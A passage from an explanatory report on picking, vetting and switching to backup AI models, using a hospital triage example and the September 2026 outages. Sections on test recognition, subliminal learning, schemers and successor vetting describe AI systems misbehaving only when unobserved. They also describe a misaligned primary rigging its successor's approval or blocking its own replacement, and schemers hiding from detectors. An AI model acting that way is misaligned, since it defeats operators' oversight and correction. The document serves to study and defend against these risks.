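Researchers who had developed this way of building software, notably Algirdas Avižienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the experiment had produced too many shared faults because it used student programmers and a looser development process than the method required. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. Their result comes from one problem and one group of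 programmers, so the factor of 50 should not be applied elsewhere. But it does show that developing versions separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

The likely reason is that some cases are harder than others for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had set out the mathematics a year before the experiment. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on case *x*. If two versions come from programmers who never communicate, the chance that both fail on a random case is

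E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the result of multiplication. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from case to case and is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that 96 per cent of the hospital's urgent messages are plainly worded and no model misses them. The other 4 per cent are vague, and each of two models independently misses half of them. Each model then misses 2 per cent of urgent messages overall. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.04 per cent missed by both, or one message in about three weeks. But both models actually miss a quarter of the vague messages, which is 1 per cent of all urgent messages, or more than one a day.

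A primary and a backup that work in different ways can fail together less often, because the cases that are hard for one may be easy for the other. For example, keyword rules might catch "chest pain" near the end of a long message about a prescription, where a model could overlook it. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that systems built with deliberately different methods could in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

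### Language models make similar mistakes

Language models from different companies have more in common than those students did, because much of their training text comes from the same public sources. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

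On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture (internal design) agreed more. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures were different.

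The 60 per cent measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The hospital needs a beta factor, which measures how often the backup is wrong when the primary is, and the 60 per cent cannot be used as one. The hospital's task has only two answers, so if both models get an urgent message wrong, both must have called it "not urgent". Their wrong answers would match 100 per cent of the time, however different the models are.

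The hospital can use its own past messages to measure how often both models miss the same urgent message. Suppose nurses identify 1,000 messages that were truly urgent. The primary, after its bad update, misses 100 of them, and the backup misses 50. If the models' errors were independent, both would miss about five of the same messages. If both miss 30 of the same messages instead, a monitor that compares the two models' answers can catch at most 70 of the primary's 100 mistakes, because the models agree on the other 30. Switching to the backup would still help, since it misses half as many urgent messages, but it would not help the patients who sent those 30.

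Two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, introduces a measure of similarity that corrects for this. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. An operator who picks the highest-scoring backup may therefore get one whose mistakes resemble the primary's, and a model used to judge the two may not detect this.

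Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, so their figures may not hold for newer models or for sorting messages. Grosvenor and colleagues also argue that when one model checks another, the checker often shares the first model's training lineage and blind spots. They do not measure this overlap, and they use the claim to recommend their own product, which gives the final decision to physics software. Physics software would not help the hospital, because it has no equations for calculating how urgent a message is.

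### When one model learns from another

A backup can also pick up the primary's faults through training. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation, and an operator might do this to get a cheap backup that runs on its own computers. If the hospital trained a small model on the primary's past decisions, and the primary had marked "a bit breathless since Tuesday" as not urgent, the small model would learn to do the same. Someone rereading the training examples could at least find that mistake.

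Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that one model can inherit a trait from another through training data in which a reader would not notice it. They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain number sequence, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent before the training. In another experiment, earlier training on insecure code had made the first model misaligned. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of ordinary questions, while comparison models almost never did.

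The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, the general-purpose models from which developers make more specialised ones. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited version of the effect. If the two models start with the same internal settings, one sufficiently small training step on the first model's outputs moves the second model towards the first, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

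In these artificial experiments, a model trained on many examples from a single source, so the results don't show how often commercial models inherit traits this way. They matter most to an operator who has stopped trusting the primary. A backup built from the same base model and trained on the primary's outputs could carry the suspected trait, and reading its training data would not show whether it does. Another company's model is much less exposed to this hidden effect, but it can still have learned visible mistakes from text the primary wrote, as any model can. Customers usually can't tell which case applies, because companies seldom publish which earlier models theirs were built from or trained on.

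### Shared weaknesses in safety training

Two unrelated models may still have the same weakness because their developers used the same methods to make them safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10 per cent of the time, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

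Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques add little enough overhead to fit into ordinary training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback has a model judge the answers against written principles, and weak-to-strong generalisation trains a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgements. These three share nearly all their weaknesses. All may fail if a model learns early in training to pretend that it has its developers' goals, if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, or if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. The main difference is that collusion threatens the two techniques in which one AI system supervises another, but not reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies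 on human ratings.

Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Dung and Mai think this could expose a deceptive model, although the debaters might collude. Representation engineering adjusts the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. It needs no second model, so collusion isn't a concern, but it might fail on a model that became deceptive early enough. Dung and Mai suggest that the two techniques together could cover most of the seven conditions, if developers can combine them.

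Dung and Mai base the comparison on argument rather than measurement, and they call it exploratory. They leave out monitoring and other controls that operate after training, and they know of no leading model trained with debate. So their table can't provide a β for two particular models, but it suggests that a competitor's model, trained by similar methods, may have the same fault that made an operator stop trusting the primary.

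Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve. For example, if models trained in the usual way began to resist shutdown, it would help developers to have another training method ready that made resistance less likely. But nobody could use a new training method within the hospital's 30 minutes.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within hours of one another. The table gives the most consistent times, converted to UTC. They come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026), and Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's status log, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

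| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | Shortly after 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | Fix at about 15:17; incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |

Published times for ChatGPT's outage conflict. OpenAI said the routing error lasted 34 minutes, according to Xinhua. But in the copy of OpenAI's status log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), the first entry is at 14:58 and engineers are not monitoring a recovery until 15:50. Xinhua also mentions a second period of errors, which could explain the difference. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* repeats two estimates of when all three services had recovered, roughly 17:00 and 19:38. The companies'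 records support the earlier time, although CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that some Claude models took longer to recover than others.

Accounts also differ on which Claude models failed. Anthropic's log entry lists Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, while International Business Times adds the older Opus 4.8 and 4.6. If the longer list is right, a customer whose backup was an older Claude model could have lost both the primary and the backup.

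Claude and Grok may rely on some of the same computing infrastructure. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to rent computing capacity from SpaceXAI, but neither company has said that the outage affected Claude.

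The timing supports the link. If each service had six outages in 90 days, a Grok outage would begin within four minutes of a Claude outage by chance in only about 0.2 per cent of 90-day periods. That figure overstates the case somewhat, because the four-minute window was chosen after seeing the data. On 21 September the same three Claude models failed again, and Hindustan Times' *Claude down update* describes a rise in complaints about Grok at the same time. Complaints are weak evidence of an outage, and Anthropic did not give the cause, but a second coincidence makes a shared dependency more likely.

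ChatGPT is harder to connect to the other two. The Bulgarian report *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември*, from Dir.bg, notes that a fault in Memphis could explain the trouble at Grok and some Claude models but not at ChatGPT. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, denied having a serious outage, and Tauschek found no broad failure at Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. He suggests that users and software moving away from the failed services may have overloaded the others. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, which doesn't directly support that idea. These accounts were written soon after the outages and may be out of date on the details of OpenAI's fault, because OpenAI has since marked its incident page as having a published write-up.

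Chance is a reasonable explanation for ChatGPT's part. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptimes of 99.64 per cent for ChatGPT and 99.4 per cent for Claude's website, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime. If each service's downtime came in six outages, an outage of one would overlap with an outage of the other by chance in about 6 per cent of 90-day periods, or roughly once in four years. The average overlap would be less than three minutes per period, because most periods would have none. On 3 September both services had problems for at least 34 minutes, about as much overlap as the average predicts for three years. An operator who plans around the average would be unprepared for an overlap that long, even if the two services are independent.

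If the hospital had used Claude as its primary and Grok as its backup, a handover that began at 13:26 would have finished at 13:47, 17 minutes after Grok started failing, and the hospital would have had no reliable system until 16:16. With ChatGPT as the backup, the system would have worked for 56 minutes before ChatGPT failed too. "Elevated errors" means that some requests still succeed, so either backup might have sorted part of the queue, but someone would have had to find and resend the rest. Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, also had trouble that morning and blamed it on the problems at Grok and Claude.

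### An inventory of shared dependencies

A better-documented case shows how two suppliers can depend on one system. In June 2025, as Tauschek recounts, Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services then failed because they relied on outside storage that stopped working during the outage. A customer who bought a service from Google and its backup from Cloudflare could have lost both.

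Before relying on a backup, the operator should therefore trace what the backup and the primary each depend on. Tauschek recommends recording every link between the organisation and the model. The table below adds the training and legal causes of shared failure that apply to AI.

| Compare | How one cause could stop or corrupt both | What the hospital should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Both models run in the same data centre | Which sites serve each model |
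| Cloud | Two providers rent from one company or region | Who hosts each provider |
| Network | Both connections use the same line, address system or traffic filter | The full route to each model |
| Login | One identity service controls access to both | Whether staff can start the backup without the usual login |
| Data | Both read the same damaged queue or hostile message | Whether a separate copy of the queue exists |
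| Prompts | Staff copied the same mistaken instruction into both | Who wrote and checked each prompt |
| Training lineage | Both come from one base model, or one learned from the other | What the developers disclose, and which past messages both models miss |
| Supplier | The company fails or closes the hospital's account | Whether one contract or reseller covers both |
| Legal jurisdiction | One government order applies to both | Which governments can stop each service |

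OpenAI's incident reports show why two models from one company can fail together. On 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at an outside supplier disrupted ChatGPT and the service that business customers connect to, according to OpenAI (2026). After service recovered, the supplier's automatic protection against attacks caused a second disruption. In another incident, OpenAI made a configuration change that stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, so logins failed across several products. In a third, OpenAI lost a regional database behind its identity service, and the remaining databases could not carry the full load.

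Some dependencies are easy to reduce. For instance, a different person can write the second prompt, although if both writers work from the same hospital policy, a mistake in it would affect both prompts. Shared data is harder to avoid because both models must read the same messages. If a patient's message arrives with half its text missing, neither model can recover the rest.

A single legal order could stop both the primary and a backup from another company. An order broader than the one against Claude Fable 5 could have covered several American providers. A model on the hospital's own computers would keep running after a provider closed its service, although an order could still make using that model illegal. A foreign provider would face different orders, but the hospital would need to check whether it could lawfully send patients' messages abroad.

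The inventory also goes out of date. Anthropic and SpaceXAI announced their computing agreement in May 2026, according to Dir.bg. A hospital that had compared Claude and Grok in April would have found no such link, and would have noticed no change in either service afterwards. The hospital should ask its providers to tell it when they change hosts, and repeat the comparison after any large computing deal.

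The nurse belongs in the inventory too. She doesn't depend on any model provider, but she may read the queue on a screen that needs the hospital's usual login, network and message database. A login failure could then stop both her and the software that sends messages to the primary. Saving a protected copy of the queue to a separate laptop every five minutes would let her start work anyway. At 100 messages an hour, the copy would lack at most about eight of the newest messages, which staff would have to retrieve another way.

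## Vetting a candidate before it is put on standby

A backup that fits the requirement list and shares few dependencies with the primary may still do the work badly. Vetting is the testing an operator does before relying on a backup. Keyword rules need little testing because staff can read them, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a very simple controller is safe. Neither method works for a large language model, so the operator has to judge it by its performance on a sample of cases.

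### Pass marks and cheap tests first

The operator should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, because it is tempting to lower a mark that a convenient candidate has just missed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, call these marks production contracts and recommend a separate one for each kind of risk, since a good average can hide poor results in one category. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95 per cent of the database code must pass its tests, and all structured output must be valid.

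For the hospital, the list might look like this:

| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed | At most 8 of 300 |
| Messages marked urgent | At most 480 a day |
| Speed | At least 120 messages an hour |
| Replies the hospital's software can read | All of them |
| Attempts to reply, close messages or change records | All blocked |
| Difficult messages | A separate mark for each kind |

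Running the easiest tests first saves effort. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint began with models that had passed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. It then dropped two open-weight OpenAI models because they could not keep to the output format its software needed. A third model, Qwen3-32B, had a similar fault, but adding examples to the prompt fixed it. Verint compared the quality of the answers only after these format tests. One of the more accurate candidates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too slow.

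Verint also counted "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer, and preferred it to one. The hospital could do the same by letting the backup refer messages it is unsure about to a nurse. The hospital would need to limit referrals, because a backup that referred every message would never miss an urgent one, even if it couldn't recognize one.

### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the candidate works through stored cases whose right answers the operator already knows. The hospital could use the 1,000 urgent messages its nurses identified earlier, mixed with ordinary ones. A replay takes hours rather than days, and staff can run every candidate on the same messages. They should set aside some of these messages for the final test, because if they adjust the prompt until it works on all 1,000 urgent ones, the final score will partly reflect how well they fitted the prompt to those messages.

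Grading is easy when the only answers are "urgent" and "not urgent". For written answers, operators often use another model as the grader, and Casey and colleagues measured how far theirs could be trusted. On Verint's own test questions, their best grader accepted about 90 per cent of the answers that people had judged right, but also about 38 per cent of those that people had judged wrong. If *c* is the true share of right answers, the share such a grader accepts is

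A = 0.905 × c + 0.375 × (1 − c)

A model right 80 per cent of the time would score 80 per cent, but one right 90 per cent of the time would score only 85, so the grader's errors would shrink the real difference by nearly half. Casey and colleagues corrected for this by having three people grade a sample of answers to estimate the grader's error rates. The sample was small, so the 38 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 58.

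### Shadow running

In shadow running, the operator gives the candidate live inputs and records its answers without acting on them, while the primary continues to do the work. This exposes problems that replaying old messages may miss, such as expired logins, rate limits and incomplete messages.

The hospital should copy each message before it reaches the primary. If the copies came from the primary's own records, the test would miss the messages that arrived while the primary was down. At the price used earlier, two and a half days of shadow running would cost about $60. The hospital would first have to confirm that it may send patients' messages to a second provider.

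Shadow running works well for sorting messages because the next message doesn't depend on how the model sorted the last one. It works less well for an AI agent that takes actions. If the primary opens one file and the candidate requests another, the candidate never receives it, and its later steps are no longer realistic. Testing an agent requires a separate copy of the system where its actions can take effect.

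### How many messages are enough

Suppose the candidate sorts *n* urgent messages without missing any. If its true miss rate is *p*, and the messages are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the candidate catches all 300 urgent messages in a test, that supports the claim that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of urgent messages. The hospital receives 120 urgent messages a day, so it would collect 300 in two and a half days.

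The hospital's limit is 5 per cent, and 60 messages without a miss would be enough to support a claim that a backup meets it. But a test that allows no misses rejects many good candidates. A backup that misses 2 per cent, as the primary normally does, would pass only about 30 per cent of the time. With 300 messages, the hospital can allow up to eight misses and still be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent. The same backup would pass this test about 85 per cent of the time.

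The confidence applies to one attempt. A candidate that really misses 5 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of passing by luck. If staff changed the prompt ten times without improving it, and tested each version on 300 new messages, the chance that at least one version passed would be roughly 30 per cent. The hospital should record every attempt, including the failures.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 messages are a random sample of those the backup will later receive, but they cover only two and a half days. Results from a quiet week in July are weak evidence of how the backup would perform during a flu outbreak in January.

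### Reading the disagreements

When the candidate and the primary give different answers, a nurse should decide which is right, without knowing which model gave which answer. If the models disagree on 2 per cent of the 6,000 messages that arrive in two and a half days, she has 120 to read, which takes about an hour. The candidate will be wrong in some cases and the primary in others. Sometimes two nurses may also disagree, which suggests that the hospital's definition of "urgent" needs revising.

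Like any comparison of two models, this review can't find the urgent messages that both miss. In the earlier example of vague messages, there would be three of these in 300. If a nurse also read 300 of the messages that both models had marked "not urgent", she would have only about a 15 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three.

To state a miss rate, the hospital has to know which messages were truly urgent. For a full answer, nurses would have to read all 6,000, which would take 50 hours at 30 seconds each. But the hospital needs to do this only once for several candidates, and it can add the results to its replay collection.

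### The days when the primary fails

When a backup takes over from a failed primary, the messages that day may differ from the average, depending on what caused the failure. A routing error at the provider has nothing to do with what patients write, so the average test is a fair guide. But if a virus with mild, hard-to-describe early symptoms is spreading, patients send so many more messages than usual that the primary becomes overloaded, and far more of the urgent messages are vague.

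The backup's miss rate on such a day depends on the mix of messages. If *w* is the share of urgent messages of a given kind and *m* is the backup's miss rate on that kind, the overall rate is the sum of *w* × *m* over all kinds. If the outbreak raised the share of vague messages from the earlier example's 4 per cent to 30 per cent, a backup that missed half of them would miss 15 per cent of all urgent messages, or 18 out of 120. That is three times the limit, even though the backup would have passed its vetting legitimately.

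Testing the backup on a larger sample of typical messages is a slow way to find this out. Of 300 urgent messages, about 12 would be vague. If the backup missed none of those 12, we could conclude only that it misses fewer than 22 per cent of vague messages. Collecting 60 vague messages by shadow running would take nearly two weeks.

The hospital should therefore build a separate test for each kind of difficult case. It can use all the messages that arrived during past incidents, and all those the primary got wrong. It can replay a Monday morning's messages at their original pace, then at twice that pace. Staff can also write examples of situations that have never happened, such as a message containing hidden instructions to the model, but these will cover only the difficulties they think of. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when language-model systems should answer or pass a request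 to a person, similarly recommends testing on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh set drawn from changed conditions.

Almost any candidate will look better than the primary on a test made up entirely of messages the primary got wrong. The useful result is how many of those messages the candidate also gets wrong.

A candidate that fails on one kind of message may still be usable. If the backup sorts plain messages well but vague ones badly, the hospital could have a nurse read everything the backup marks "not urgent" during an outbreak, provided it has enough nurses.

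### Tools, permissions and formats

A backup can judge every message correctly and still fail because the surrounding software can't use its answers. Chishti and colleagues gave seven Claude models 25 programming prompts, running each prompt several times. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output did not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data, and some models added explanations to answers that should have been only code. The trial was small and the researchers ran it by hand, so it shows which faults occur but not how often.

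Suppose the hospital's software treats every reply except the single word "urgent" as "not urgent". If a backup answers "This message appears to be urgent" for each urgent patient, the software will send them all to the back of the queue. The software should send any reply it can't parse to a nurse, and staff should test this with malformed replies.

Staff should test the backup's permissions from its own account. They should confirm that it can read the queue and change its order, then try to close a message and check that the system blocks it. An engineer's account usually has wider permissions, so a test run from one could pass even if the backup's account had too little access to do its job or a dangerous amount.

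### The person who signs

One named person should then accept or reject the candidate, and it shouldn't be the engineer who wrote the prompt. At the hospital, that person might be the head of nursing. An engineer can report that the backup missed eight messages in 300, but isn't the right person to decide whether patients should bear that risk.

The approval should name the exact model version, prompt, tools and account, and include the test results and known weaknesses. Someone who starts the backup at 3 a.m. needs to know that it misses half of the vague messages. The approval should also state which changes cancel it, because a language model can change a lot while everything around it stays the same.

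### A new model under an old prompt

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested whether a newer model does at least as well as an older one on a task fairly close to the hospital's. Models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared the grades with people's. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model.

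Newer models were not consistently better. On one of the two collections, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini under a simple prompt lowered exact agreement with people from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent. Under a second prompt, which had the model grade passages by how well they answered a set of questions, the same change raised agreement from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent. A candidate's score therefore applies to the combination of model and prompt.

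Improvements in the average also hid new mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but 5.7 per cent of the judgements went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment three times and found almost no variation, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the changes. The causes they identified included reading the criteria too strictly and matching keywords superficially. A hospital backup that made either mistake could miss a patient who described a serious symptom in unusual words.

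Predicting which answers would go wrong would save the operator work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of small open-weight models. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. No single sign worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, while on harder mathematics and on code, comparing the two versions' probabilities often added useful information.

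Confidence was also much less useful without knowing which answers the old model had got right, as is usual in live work. On one multiple-choice test, its score for ranking the failures fell from at least 0.82 to at most 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The hospital therefore can't replace the nurse's review with a rule such as "check only the answers the backup is unsure of".

The evidence on rewriting prompts for a new model is mixed. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that one application's prompts had to grow from a few lines to a page when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. Casey and colleagues tried three ways of adapting Verint's prompt to a new model and found none that was clearly better than the original. An operator should test the old prompt on the backup first and rewrite it only if the results are poor.

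### Inherited histories

Some backups also inherit a record of the primary's work, such as notes on a patient's earlier messages. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that this record can change how the new model behaves. They had AI agents do linked tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search, and replaced the model partway through. A weaker model generally did better with a stronger model's history than with its own. A stronger model generally did worse with a weaker model's history than with its own, even when the two histories contained the same successes and failures.

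The new models had picked up some of the old ones' working habits. The larger of two Qwen models often mentioned checking its work while shopping when it had its own history, but did so about as rarely as the smaller model after inheriting that model's history. Replacing the inherited history with summaries raised the larger model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9 per cent of the remaining tasks, which was still below its score with its own history. When the smaller model inherited the larger one's work, using summaries instead of the full record lowered its score from 28.6 to 14.7 per cent.

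A candidate that passes tests when starting with no prior context may do worse after a real handover. If the hospital's backup will see the primary's notes, the tests should include those notes, with some from a period when the primary was failing.

### Silent updates

Approval covers the model the operator tested, but a provider can change a hosted model without telling anyone. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and services of nine AI companies. All nine offered versioned model names, but only five documented a way for customers to lock in, or "pin", an exact version. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety documents. From May 2024, DeepSeek served several successive versions of its model under the same name, "deepseek-chat".

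A pinned version reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the provider may still change the hidden instructions, the safety classifiers or the routing around the model. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next. A single case could be chance, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives broader evidence. The researchers checked 189 model connections at ten providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. At one hosting company, Fireworks, they detected an average of 2.2 changes a year per connection. At that rate, the hospital's approved backup would change about every five and a half months.

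Their detector sends a very short request and compares the probabilities the model gives for the next token. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. The method needs a provider that reveals these probabilities, and it shows only that something has changed, not whether the change matters to patients. Tools that identify which model is answering solve a different problem because, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out, the configuration may differ from the one the customer evaluated a month earlier even if the provider has not replaced the model.

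After any change, the hospital should rerun its fixed set of messages and count how many outcomes differ. *RADE* calls this share behavioural drift:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here *g* is the outcome the system chooses for message *x*, such as "urgent", "not urgent" or "refer to a nurse". If 12 outcomes in 1,000 changed, D would be 1.2 per cent, and a nurse would have 12 messages to read. Some of the changes may be improvements, but if any are new misses, the earlier approval no longer holds and the vetting starts again. The hospital also needs a schedule of repeat tests, since it may never hear about a change to the system.

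### Why the primary should not judge its successor

Grading a backup against the primary's answers builds the primary's mistakes into the test, though it is convenient because the primary has already sorted every message. After the bad update in the earlier example, the primary missed 10 per cent of urgent messages, or 30 out of 300. An exact copy of the faulty primary would get a perfect score on this test, while a backup that correctly marked those 30 messages as urgent would appear to have raised 30 false alarms.

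A misaligned primary would be worse, because it could approve a successor that shared its aims, or fail every candidate so that nobody could replace it. The hospital would probably not notice at the time, because operators vet backups while they still trust the primary. By the time they doubt the primary, they already trust the backup, partly because the primary approved it.

A model from another developer makes a better judge, although its mistakes may resemble those of the models it is judging. People still have to grade a sample to find out how often the judge is wrong, as Casey and colleagues did. For the hospital, the nurses should decide the result by reading the messages, and a model can help by finding the ones most worth reading.

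### Models that recognise tests

Competence tests show what a candidate can do, but an operator worried about misalignment also wants to know whether the candidate would misbehave if it thought it could get away with it. For instance, staff might make a forbidden permission appear to be available and see whether the candidate uses it. The result means little if the candidate realizes it is being tested.

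Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to such suspicions, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. These models are from last year, and there is no obvious reason to expect newer ones to be worse at spotting tests.

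A pass on a test that the model recognises is still good evidence of competence, because the model may try harder but can't show an ability it doesn't have. It is weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a candidate misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests. Only 30 of 300 clean trials would count, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. If it recognised every test, the trials would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it believes it isn't being tested.

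With shadow running, the hospital's candidate would have little way to tell the test from live work, because it would receive the same prompt and the same kind of message in both. Shadow running could still miss a fault that only a rare message or a later date would trigger, and an agent could notice that its actions have no effect. The permissions check limits the damage in these cases because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

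### AI systems that vet their successors

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a far larger handover. People would let AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, as well as manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. Redwood argues that as AI systems become more capable, checking their decisions will become an increasing burden and controlling them will eventually become impossible. It calls this handover "deference" and asks how to make it safer, especially if there is little time.

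The argument requires only that the first AI systems be good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser, so that each generation corrects some of the faults of the last. Redwood Research calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference", because a system that starts inside it tends to move towards better behaviour. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but doesn't know how hard it would be to get into. Given a good start, it tentatively estimates a more than 90 per cent chance that the AI systems would manage the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over outside dangers.

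It recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than necessary. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be schemers, which pretend to be aligned while pursuing other aims. They would also work much faster than people, so waiting for more capable ones would gain little.

The proposed vetting resembles the hospital's on a larger scale. Developers could have a system redo research whose results are not in its training data, or try unpublished research problems. They could give it real safety work in small pieces, or tempt it with chances to cheat. They could also train versions under weaker and stronger supervision and measure how quickly behaviour deteriorates as tasks become harder to check. If the systems would later work alone for months, a trial could last a fifth of that time.

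All this requires that the first systems are not scheming, that nobody has tampered with their training, and that they do not behave differently because they recognise a test. The post mostly assumes these conditions rather than establishing them. Even if they hold, Redwood Research expects the tests to give useful signals but not high assurance. For some of the most important work, people might need months or years to check a project that an AI system finished in weeks. Redwood regards deferring to AI systems in a hurry as very dangerous and would much prefer more time.

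The main objection is that the people at the start of the chain may not be able to tell a good argument about alignment from a bad one. In that case, they will reward the arguments they find convincing, and training will produce a system that is good at convincing them. A nurse can eventually find out whether a patient's message was urgent, but nobody has an equivalent way to check a plan for controlling systems more capable than any that exist.

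One reply is to have each system vet a successor only slightly more capable than itself. But if each generation had a 2 per cent chance of approving a badly flawed successor, the chance of at least one such approval in 20 generations would be about 33 per cent. The basin argument is that later systems would find and repair many of these flaws. That works only if the flawed systems still try to repair them, so the first generations matter most.

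If developers caught an early system scheming, training it until the detector stopped reacting might only teach it to hide its scheming. They could instead discard it and train another by a different method, using the detector only to accept or reject the result. Suppose half of all training runs produced a schemer, and the detector caught 90 per cent of schemers without flagging any honest systems. Of 100 runs, 50 honest systems and five schemers would pass, so about 9 per cent of the accepted systems would be schemers. Repeating the process would not raise that share as long as each attempt was independent of the last. In practice, developers would learn which methods tended to pass, and some of those might produce schemers that the detector would miss.

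## Deciding when to switch

An operator with an approved backup still needs a rule for when to switch. The rule should switch while the backup can still recover the situation, but not so early that it needlessly gives up good work from the primary. Control engineers have a precise rule for machines whose motion they can predict, such as vehicles and aircraft. The hospital can use a similar rule for outages but has to rely on samples and statistics when the primary gives wrong answers.

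### The Simplex architecture

The rule comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed. Its primary is a high-performance but unverified controller, such as a neural network, and its backup is a simple controller that engineers have proved safe. A decision module, also verified, combines the monitor and the switching rule. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update software while a system was running (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*).

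The system repeats the same steps, usually many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
2. The primary proposes a command.
3. The decision module predicts where that command would lead.
4. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the module passes the command on.
5. If not, the module discards the command and gives control to the backup.

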